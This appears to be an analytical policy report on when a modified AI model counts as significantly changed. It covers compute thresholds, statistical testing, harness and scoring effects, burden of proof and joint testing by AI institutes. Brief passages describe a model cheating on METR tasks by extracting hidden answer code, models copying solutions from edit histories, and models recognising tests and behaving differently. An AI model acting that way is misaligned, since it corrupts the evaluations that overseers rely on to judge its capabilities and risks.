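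A large developer must follow the criterion it has published. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to publish a required report or breaks its own framework. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists the same maximum penalties for Illinois. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied. The auditor can determine whether a developer applied its own criterion, but the law does not specify how strict that criterion should be.

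Compute determines which models these laws cover. In New York and Illinois, the count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a total of 1.05 × 10^26, making the model a frontier model. Once a model is covered, the laws set no amount or share of compute for deciding whether a new version is substantially modified.

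The laws also seem unlikely to make an ordinary downstream modifier responsible. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those activities do not include fine-tuning, but New York's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use, so the firm that trains a model on contracts would probably not qualify.

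New York, California and Illinois could still fill this gap. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in that state's law every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

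Two bills contain more explicit tests. One, in the Illinois General Assembly, would exempt a developer from certain duties if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or critical risks between its model and one it has already evaluated. The exemption resembles the lighter procedure in the EU Code but does not itself mention benchmark results.

The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding a feature. Read literally, the definition might not cover retraining that makes a model much more capable if the developer offers it in the same way as before. It also doesn't specify when an assessment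 is necessary. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set criteria, so a federal agency would decide what the states leave to developers.

### The developers' own triggers

Before the EU adopted its criterion, the largest developers were using "effective compute" to decide when to repeat their safety tests. This measure counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations performed. If a developer uses twice as much compute and a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

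In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last model assessed. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, in connection with automated tests in risky areas, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. If methods have not improved, a fourfold increase means adding three times the original compute, nine times as much as the Commission's criterion. The six-month criterion covered the many smaller improvements that would never add up to a fourfold increase. In version 3, in force since February 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Regular reports do not depend on how much compute went into the latest version.

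OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead covers new frontier models, updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and deployment changes that make earlier capability or safeguard reports no longer applicable. Its examples of such changes nearly match those in the *FRONTIER Act*. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

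Under its original Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 framework, the company carries out a further risk assessment if a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

These companies replaced a precise compute figure with words such as "significant" and "material", even though they know their own compute exactly. They probably did so because much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and better tools. But they also run capability tests routinely, and a company that decides for itself when to test again needs less legal certainty than a modifier that risks a fine.

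### Measured changes and undefined words

The FDA's plans and the EU Code's lighter procedure measure the product instead of training compute. The high-risk test and the Blue Guide rely on a comparison with an earlier assessment, which can include measurements but sets no numerical threshold. The three state laws avoid compute here only because they leave "substantially modified" undefined, so each developer decides what it means. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have test results but have not published how large a difference must be to count as significant.

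The tests in the FDA's plans and the EU Code measure change most directly, but they determine only what a company must do about its own product. The tests that can make another company responsible depend on an intended purpose or a documented risk assessment. A test under section 3.2 that measured change directly would also have to determine whether another company becomes responsible, and none of these rules offers a complete precedent for that combination.

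| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides first | Evidence | Consequence | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Whoever makes the change | Initial conformity assessment | New assessment; a third party becomes the provider | None |
| Blue Guide | Unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type, with a new or greater hazard | Whoever alters the product | Original risk assessment | Altered product counts as new | None |
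| FDA change plans | Significant change outside the authorised plan | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | Tests against limits set in advance | New application | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Material doubt about the reasons for accepting the risk | Provider, supervised by the AI Office | Model report, evaluations, incidents | New assessment and updated report | Optional trigger for lighter tests |
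| California, New York, Illinois | "Substantially modified" model, undefined | Developer | Developer's own criterion | New transparency report | Determines which models the law covers |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements | Anthropic | Automated tests and compute estimates | Comprehensive assessment | One of two triggers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New frontier model, large capability gain or significant change in deployment | OpenAI | Earlier reports and new evaluations | New internal review | No fixed figure |
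| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Google DeepMind | Capability evaluations | Further risk assessment | No fixed figure |

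## Separating change from noise and setting the line

Testing the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same score, so a tester who finds a difference between an original and a modified model has to work out whether chance alone could have produced it. Someone also has to decide how large a difference must be to count as legally significant. This is separate from statistical significance, which even a tiny difference can have if chance is an unlikely explanation.

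### A paired comparison

Suppose a tester gives both models the same 500 questions. The modified model alone answers 40 of them correctly, and the original model alone answers 25. The models are both right or both wrong on the other 435, so those questions don't affect the difference in their scores. The modified model therefore answers 15 more questions correctly, a gain of 3.0 percentage points.

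The 500 questions are only a sample of those the tester could have asked. With b = 40, c = 25 and n = 500, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(65 − 0.45) / 500 ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. The result is therefore compatible with no improvement at all, and also with an improvement of six points.

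Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison much more precise. If the tester had given each model a different set of 500 questions and found scores of 70% and 73%, the interval would run from −2.6 to 8.6 percentage points, because one set might have been harder. The tester would need about three times as many questions to match the precision of the paired comparison.

With 2,000 shared questions and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 4.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the true difference is 3 points and 13% of questions are answered correctly by exactly one of the two models, as in this example, a tester needs about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

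These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same contract provide less information than ten about different contracts, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty from the number of contracts. If the models' answers are partly random, the tester can ask each question several times and average the results. This reduces that noise but not the noise from the choice of questions.

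### Running many tests

A tester who runs 20 independent benchmarks on two equally good models, using the usual 5% significance level for each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent change (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

The simplest method, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, a change on any one of them counts only if it is significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. This also makes real changes harder to detect. In the example with 500 questions, a gain would have to reach about 4.9 points instead of 3.2.

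It is often better to choose a few deciding measures before testing, such as the distance between the original and modified models' capability profiles. This stops a modifier from running 20 benchmarks and reporting only the ones that show no change, and a regulator from doing the reverse. If another benchmark gives an unexpected result, the tester can check it with new questions.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

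In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Both came from Anthropic, so the significant-change test did not apply, but a downstream modifier would have to make the same kind of comparison. One task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for the later checkpoint.

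The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but ten runs per group are very few. If the nine successes were distributed at random over the 20 runs, the two groups would differ by at least three successes in about 37% of cases (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), so chance could easily explain the result. Taken alone, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate between 26% and 88%.

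A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides some further evidence of a change. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 runs. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that difference is about 0.21. An exact test that combines the two simulations, while comparing the checkpoints separately within each, gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is stronger evidence than either simulation alone, but it is still not significant at the usual 5% level.

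A test with ten runs can easily miss a large improvement, so it would be wrong to conclude that the checkpoints were equally capable. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combines several cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, describes the version released in April as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint, and these are probably the two versions tested.

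An easier way to gain precision is to record how far each run gets. A run that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 5 both count as failures in the success rate, but the average number of steps reflects the difference. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

### How large a change in task length has to be

Time horizons express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, and their confidence intervals are particularly wide. In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes, roughly a factor of two either way. If a company modified such a model and the new estimate had an independent error of the same size, the new estimate would have to be about 2.7 times as long (2^√2), or roughly six hours, before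 the tester could rule out chance.

The AI Security Institute calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks leading models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a 2.7-fold increase takes about six months. Comparing two separately published intervals could therefore miss a modification equivalent to several months of frontier progress.

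A modifier can do better by giving both models the same tasks and estimating the uncertainty of the difference directly. The AI Security Institute calculates the intervals for its own cybersecurity tasks by bootstrapping, and a tester can adapt this method to a pair of models:

1. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, and then draw runs from each task in the same way.
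2. Calculate both models' time horizons on this set, and the ratio between them.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

If a random set contains unusually easy tasks, both models' time horizons rise, so their ratio changes less than either horizon. Errors in the estimated human working times also partly cancel out, which matters because the Institute timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

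Pairing cannot help when the tasks are too easy. Only six of the Institute's tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If a company improved that model, its success rate on these tasks could not rise, and the upper end of the interval would remain very uncertain.

### Kinds of line

The next step is to compare the interval with a line. Suppose a gain of at least 5 points counts as a significant change. An interval from −0.1 to 6.1 leaves the question open because it includes 5. An interval from 1.4 to 4.6 shows that the model has improved, but by less than 5 points. An interval from 5.5 to 8.7 would put the gain above the line. A regulator that looked only for statistical significance would treat the second case as a significant change, and with enough test questions it would treat almost every modification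 that way.

The line can be a minimum distance between the original and modified models, such as 1.0 on the sum of the differences in their capability profiles. This fits the wording of section 3.2 most closely, because the Commission asks about a change. But the distance does not show whether the modified model has become dangerous or merely caught up with models already on sale.

The line can instead be a level that the modified model must not cross. This suits dangerous capabilities, where the level itself matters. But as with the capability index, even a trivial improvement can put a model over the line. Measurement error also matters most near the line. A model whose true level is exactly on it will test above it about half the time.

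A regulator could also compare the change with the usual gap between successive releases. Epoch AI uses a similar scale, placing Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. "Equivalent to six months of progress" is easier to understand than a distance of 1.0, but the amount of change it represents depends on the pace of progress. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. A modification that doubled this length would have exceeded a six-month line under the November estimate but not the February one.

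Gains and losses may need separate lines. Skills are easier to remove than to add, so a single line would mostly catch models that were compressed too crudely. A regulator concerned about misuse could set a strict line for gains in dangerous skills, say 0.5 of a level, and a looser one of 1.0 for losses of ordinary skills. Customers would still find out about serious damage.

Regulators in other industries avoid a single sharp boundary. Williams and colleagues describe how drug companies in the EU and the UK can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the authority but need prior approval for major ones. Aviation regulators also distinguish minor changes from major ones, and may require a new type certificate if the redesign is extensive enough. For a general-purpose model, the modifier could be required to submit a short notice with the test results if the distance is between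 0.8 and 1.5, and would become a provider only if it is larger. An error near a boundary would then have smaller consequences. But section 3.2 offers only two outcomes, so the Commission would have to change its guidelines to add a middle tier, and it might also need a legal basis for the duty to notify.

### Why the Joint Research Centre study sets no number

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for profile distance or for CAPA, which measures how similar two models' answers are. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and call the profile-distance threshold "mostly a policy choice". They also say they lack the data to inform that choice, namely how many altered models would count as new at each possible threshold.

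A regulator could collect that data by testing a sample of modified models. Suppose it measured 200 and found that 80 were more than 0.3 from their originals, 30 were more than 1.0 away and 10 were more than 2.0 away. A line at 0.3 would make 40% of the modifiers providers, a line at 1.0 would make 15% providers, and a line at 2.0 only 5%. The Commission could not set the line at 0.3 if it wants to keep its expectation that few modifiers become providers. The sample would need to include modifications that companies sell, weighted by how common they are, because a sample of unusual research models would give misleading percentages.

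The regulator also needs to know how much the results for an unchanged model differ between two tests. Suppose each of the four levels in a profile has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, independent of the others. If the distance between two profiles is the sum of the four absolute differences, two tests of the same model would be 0.45 apart on average, and about one pair in twenty would be more than 0.75 apart. With a line at 0.3, the regulator would classify most unchanged models as new. It would have to set the line well above this noise or require more precise tests.

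Neither kind of data can determine how to weigh the two possible errors. Setting the line too low makes companies pay for unnecessary duties, while setting it too high leaves customers and regulators without information about models that have really changed. Williams and colleagues recommend monitoring harm from modified models before placing duties on downstream developers. This monitoring would provide some evidence about the second error.

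The Commission's plans for 2026 suggest a focus on compute. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranks systemic-risk criteria lower. The note covers secondary legislation, not the guidelines, so the Commission could still revise section 3.2 separately.

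### Splitting a change into small steps

Wherever the line is set, a company could try to stay below it by making several small modifications. In section 3.2, the European Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification" but does not say whether successive modifications count together. A company that trains a model three times, each time with 15% of the original compute, uses 45% in total, but no single step meets the one-third criterion.

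Measuring each modification against the latest version of a model, rather than the first, can make it easier to stay below the one-third criterion. Suppose the original model took 100 units of compute and a company adds 30, which is below a third. It then adds 40 more. If the second addition is measured against the 130-unit version, its share is 31%, and the company has still not met the criterion after adding 70 units.

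Direct tests can also miss a large change made in small steps, if each step is too small to distinguish from noise. If each of four versions gains 3 points over the one before, and each comparison has an interval of about 3.1 points either way, the tester may find no clear change at any step. Yet the last version is 12 points better than the original model, and comparing those two would easily show the difference.

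For the compute criterion, the remedy is to add up all the compute a company has used since it first obtained the model. Companies under common ownership should count as one, because otherwise a group could give each step to a different subsidiary. A regulator could also require a new comparison whenever the accumulated compute or number of updates reaches a fixed amount. If a company comes close to the line several times, the regulator should ask for its records. That pattern alone does not prove evasion, since a cautious company also stops short of a threshold when it wants to avoid duties it cannot afford.

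### One modification under three rules

Regulators can combine compute with direct measurements in different ways. Suppose a software company modifies a model with systemic risk that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company uses 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12% of the original training compute, mainly to improve the model's reasoning. All the thresholds in this example are invented except the one for compute.

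| Criterion | Result | 95% interval | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 12% | – | more than a third |
| Capabilities | distance of 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Generality | four strong domains before and after | – | a change of one domain |
| Systemic risk | safe responses fall from 96% to 94% | a fall of 0.4 to 3.6 points | a fall of 5 points |

The fall in safe responses is real, because its interval excludes zero, but it is below the line. The capability distance is above the line, though its interval leaves some doubt.

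One option is to use compute as a first screen and let either side rebut the result with measurements. At 12% of the original compute, the company is presumed not to be a provider. To overturn this, the Commission would have to show that the distance is at least 1.0, which it cannot do with 95% confidence because the interval starts at 0.9. If the company had used 40% of the original compute and obtained the same test results, it would be presumed to be a provider unless it could show that the distance is below 1.0. It could not show this because the interval extends to 1.5.

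If meeting any one criterion is enough and the decision is based on the best estimates, the company becomes a provider because of the capability distance alone. If all four criteria must be met, it does not become a provider, even at 40%, because neither generality nor systemic risk has changed enough.

| Rule | Verdict at 12% of compute | Verdict at 40% of compute | Who mainly bears the errors |
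|---|---|---|---|
| Compute screen with rebuttal | Not a provider | Provider | Customers and the public below a third, the modifier above it |
| Any one criterion | Provider | Provider | The modifier |
| All criteria | Not a provider | Not a provider | Customers and the public |

The any-one rule follows the Commission's wording most closely, since section 3.2 refers to a change in generality, capabilities "or" systemic risk. But it raises the risk of false alarms. If a modification changes nothing, and each of three independent measurements has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing its line, the modifier has a 14% chance of being wrongly classed as a provider. To compensate, each line would have to be harder to cross.

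Requiring all criteria almost eliminates such false alarms but misses many real changes. Even if a modification changed all three properties, and each test had an 80% chance of detecting its change, all three tests would succeed only 51% of the time. A modification that removed a model's safeguards but left its abilities intact would not meet the rule. The rule is therefore unsuitable for section 3.2, even if modifiers might prefer it.

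Williams and colleagues propose a mixed rule for modifications of models that are already regulated. It covers developers who knowingly weaken the safeguards and those who have other reasons to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable, for example a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks used in high-risk domains, or a large amount of compute. For compute, they give 10% of the threshold for regulating original models as an example of a cautious starting point. With the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this would be 10^24 FLOP, so the software company would be covered.

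Under the proposal, the company would only have to register and show either that the modification does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that the company has taken measures against that risk. These duties are lighter than those of a systemic-risk provider, so a false alarm burdens the company less and the regulator can set a threshold that flags more modifications.

### The burden of proof

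In the example with the compute screen, identical test results led to opposite verdicts because the burden of proof fell on a different party. The Commission has not said who bears that burden under section 3.2. Technology's Legal Edge reads the one-third criterion as a general presumption of significant change, which would put the burden on the modifier above a third. It would then be natural for the Commission to bear the burden below a third, as it does when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

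For the separate presumption of high-impact capabilities, the European Commission places the burden on the provider, but with procedural safeguards. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear it and give it access to the file. The final decision must give reasons. The Commission can reverse an acceptance if the provider's information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The same safeguards would make sense for a modifier seeking to rebut the one-third criterion.

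To meet the burden, a modifier should have to show that the whole interval lies below the line, not merely fail to find a difference. This corresponds to the requirement for generic medicines, whose makers have to demonstrate equivalence to the original, as Williams and colleagues point out. A modifier that tested the model on only ten questions would then fail because its interval would be far too wide.

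The burden of proof also determines who has a reason to pay for better tests. Suppose the estimated distance is 0.8, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.1, and the line for a significant change is 1.0. If the modifier has to prove that the change is too small, it can test on four times as many tasks, which would halve the width of the interval. If the estimate stayed at 0.8, the new interval would run from 0.65 to 0.95, entirely below the line. If the Commission has to prove that the change is significant, the modifier is better off with the imprecise result and has no reason to test further. A regulator that keeps the burden of proof for modifications below a third of the compute should therefore set a minimum precision for the modifier's tests or be prepared to run its own.

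## Getting the same verdict from different providers and regulators

Two testers can apply the same threshold to the same pair of models, ask enough questions, and still disagree about whether the model has changed significantly. This is because a score depends partly on the tester's choices, and a confidence interval only accounts for chance. One such choice is the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules used to test the model. These choices can change a score more than many modifications would.

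### The harness

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so it can reuse earlier work.

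The gap between the two harnesses also depended on how much reasoning the tester allowed. It was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). A tester who used different reasoning settings for the original and modified models could therefore measure a large change even if the two models were identical.

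News coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. With both models on the same harness, the difference was 55 points instead of 92. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that the site's own launch report had made the same comparison.

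OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI wants testers to use the settings of its own products. That is fair if the aim is to learn what customers get, though OpenAI has an interest in the change because its scores would rise. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness for comparing providers and now reports both results, each labelled.

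Testing both models under the same harness avoids the most basic mistake, but doesn't settle which harness to use. Suppose a company trained Astra to take better notes. Its score could rise a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, where there is no room left to improve. Two regulators using different harnesses could each run a fair comparison and reach opposite verdicts.

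### The scoring rules

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
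|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. If a company's training made a model more likely to exploit faulty tests but no better at programming, its time horizon could rise under one rule and fall under another. Reporting cheating separately, as a change in propensity, would be clearer. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the original and modified models would need identical instructions.

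Free-text answers raise a different scoring problem, because testers often use another language model to mark them. In *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, two such judge models disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In most languages, the judges marked more leniently than the humans. Using the same judge for the original and modified models cancels only some of this error. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, so training that changed only a model's style could change its marks.

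### Unequal elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one unmodified model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same reading test, SQuAD2.0, which includes questions the text cannot answer. They deliberately prompted it differently. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results as F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it found:

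- the UK gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and measured 73.3;
- Singapore gave basic instructions and four worked examples, and measured 77.5;
- the US gave detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompts, and measured 82.7.

The UK and US institutes' scores were 9.4 points apart, although their stated margins of error were 0.4 and 0.3 points. A modifier could hide a gain of that size by testing the original model with the US institute's prompts and the modified model with the UK institute's prompts.

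The bias can also unintentionally go the other way and exaggerate the change. A company that has worked on its modified model for months knows how to prompt it well, and may test the original only briefly. Using identical prompts is not always fair either, because training can change which prompts work best. It would be fairer to spend the same number of hours improving the prompts for each model, and to report the results with basic prompts as well.

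### Faulty questions and known answers

In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and automatic tests check each result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 of those (27.4% of all public tasks), while experienced engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others let incomplete solutions pass. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, so even careful reviewers disagree about which tasks to exclude.

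Broken tasks in a benchmark can change the verdict. If 30% of the tasks are broken and neither model can solve them, a 10-point gain on the remaining tasks becomes a 7-point gain overall. With a threshold of 8 points, a regulator that removed the broken tasks would find a significant change, while one that kept them would not.

Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 deleted problems, together 42% of the original set. The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts. A modifier that compared the original model's score on the old edition with its own model's score on the new one would still mistake the effect of the corrections for an effect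 of its training.

A sound question also loses its value once a model has been trained on the answer. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, partly for this reason, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A company that fine-tunes a model on public code may accidentally include such answers, which will make its modification look larger than it is. If the original model was already trained on the answers, its high score may hide a real improvement.

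Models can also look up answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that in an experiment by the coding company Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the testers blocked access to the projects' edit histories and limited access to the internet. The account is second-hand and Cursor sells a competing model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the edit histories.

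### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, describes models that distinguish tests from real use. If a modification made a model better at detecting tests, its rate of safe responses could stay the same in tests but fall in real use.

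More realistic tasks may help, and UK AISI recommends them partly for this reason. But METR warns that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Downstream modifiers rarely have such access to the original model.

### What a modifier can find out, and what it wants to find

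For its test of Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and answers to a questionnaire. A company that fine-tunes a model through an API may have none of these. It may also lack the weights and the answer probabilities, which would rule out some of the comparisons in earlier sections. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may be unable to identify the risks of their own modifications because they lack access or information.

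METR's assessment of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows how much such information can matter. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement on earlier ones. Its estimated time horizon was 162 minutes, but the range of 75 to 350 minutes was far too wide to support that verdict alone. METR also cited the absence of risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives and what it could do in its environment. An evaluator working for a downstream modifier could seldom compare all of these with the original model.

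Testing can also be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,100 on Astra's best Standard run and $18,800 on its best Provider Adapter run. Testing an original and a modified model of this kind under both harnesses would cost roughly $90,000 for a single benchmark. Smaller models are cheaper to test, but those who modify them often have smaller budgets.

A company that modifies a model avoids a provider's duties if it finds no significant change, so it has a reason to understate improvements by choosing a nearly solved benchmark or prompting its model carelessly. When it markets the model, it has a reason to emphasize those improvements. If it advertises a large improvement in reasoning but tells the Commission that the model has not changed significantly, the Commission should ask for the tests behind both claims.

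### Regulators with different powers and different laws

Regulators might disagree even if every modifier were candid. A regulator that can obtain a model's weights can measure things that one using the public service cannot. Regulators also differ in staff and experience. For example, only three members of the international network of AI institutes, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests in the network's third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

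The same measurements can lead to different legal results. Suppose a company retrains another developer's model using 40% of the original training compute and shows that the model's abilities have barely changed. In the EU, the company meets the one-third criterion and may count as a provider. In New York, it is probably not a frontier developer, and in California, whether a new report is required depends on whether a covered developer considers the model "substantially modified". Joint testing can make measurements consistent, but only legislators can remove these legal differences.

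Within the EU, the Commission can test the models itself. Its enforcement powers, in force since 2 August 2026, apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as Stan reports. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, to appoint independent experts, and to request access through an API or to the source code. It could therefore ask the original provider for the version that the modifier started from, which would supply the missing baseline if the provider has kept a copy.

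In the first known use of the new powers, the AI Office sent a round of information requests on 24 August. Such requests collect documents and explanations but do not measure a model. Section 3.2 of the guidelines does not name a benchmark, harness or scoring rule, so a modifier cannot yet reproduce the test the Commission might run.

### What joint testing has achieved

The pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes is the best evidence that testers can remove differences by working together, but some differences remained. The institutes also tested Llama 3.1 405B on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

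The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to different limits on the length of the answers and different methods of extracting the final number from the text. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score was 96.2%, and the range across the three institutes had shrunk from 6.5 points to 1.6. This took weekly meetings between willing partners, and a modifier in a dispute with a regulator would have less reason to share its logs.

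The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with contributions from Australia and from institutes and government offices in Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

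In its third joint testing exercise, the network tested AI agents. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on 119 hacking tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). They started from shared settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and each then varied different settings. Most variations made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing one tool did not significantly affect success, and doubling the token limit barely improved it.

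This is encouraging, but the network warns of limited statistical power and a small choice of models. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did matter for one of the two models. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one, while UK AISI names Model F in its summary of the same exercise. The models also differed in other settings that limit randomness, so giving both the same temperature did not put them under the same conditions.

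The number of attempts also affects the result. In the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 39. A tester who counts a task as solved after any success in ten attempts will rate a model much higher than a tester who averages the ten results.

None of the three exercises was designed to compare an original model with a modified version, so the most relevant question is still open, which is whether the institutes would agree on the change even where they disagree on the scores. If each institute tested both models in its own way, much of the nine-point gap on SQuAD2.0 might cancel out, because the same prompts would raise or lower both scores. An exercise with one such pair could test this.

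### Laboratories, reference models and reporting rules

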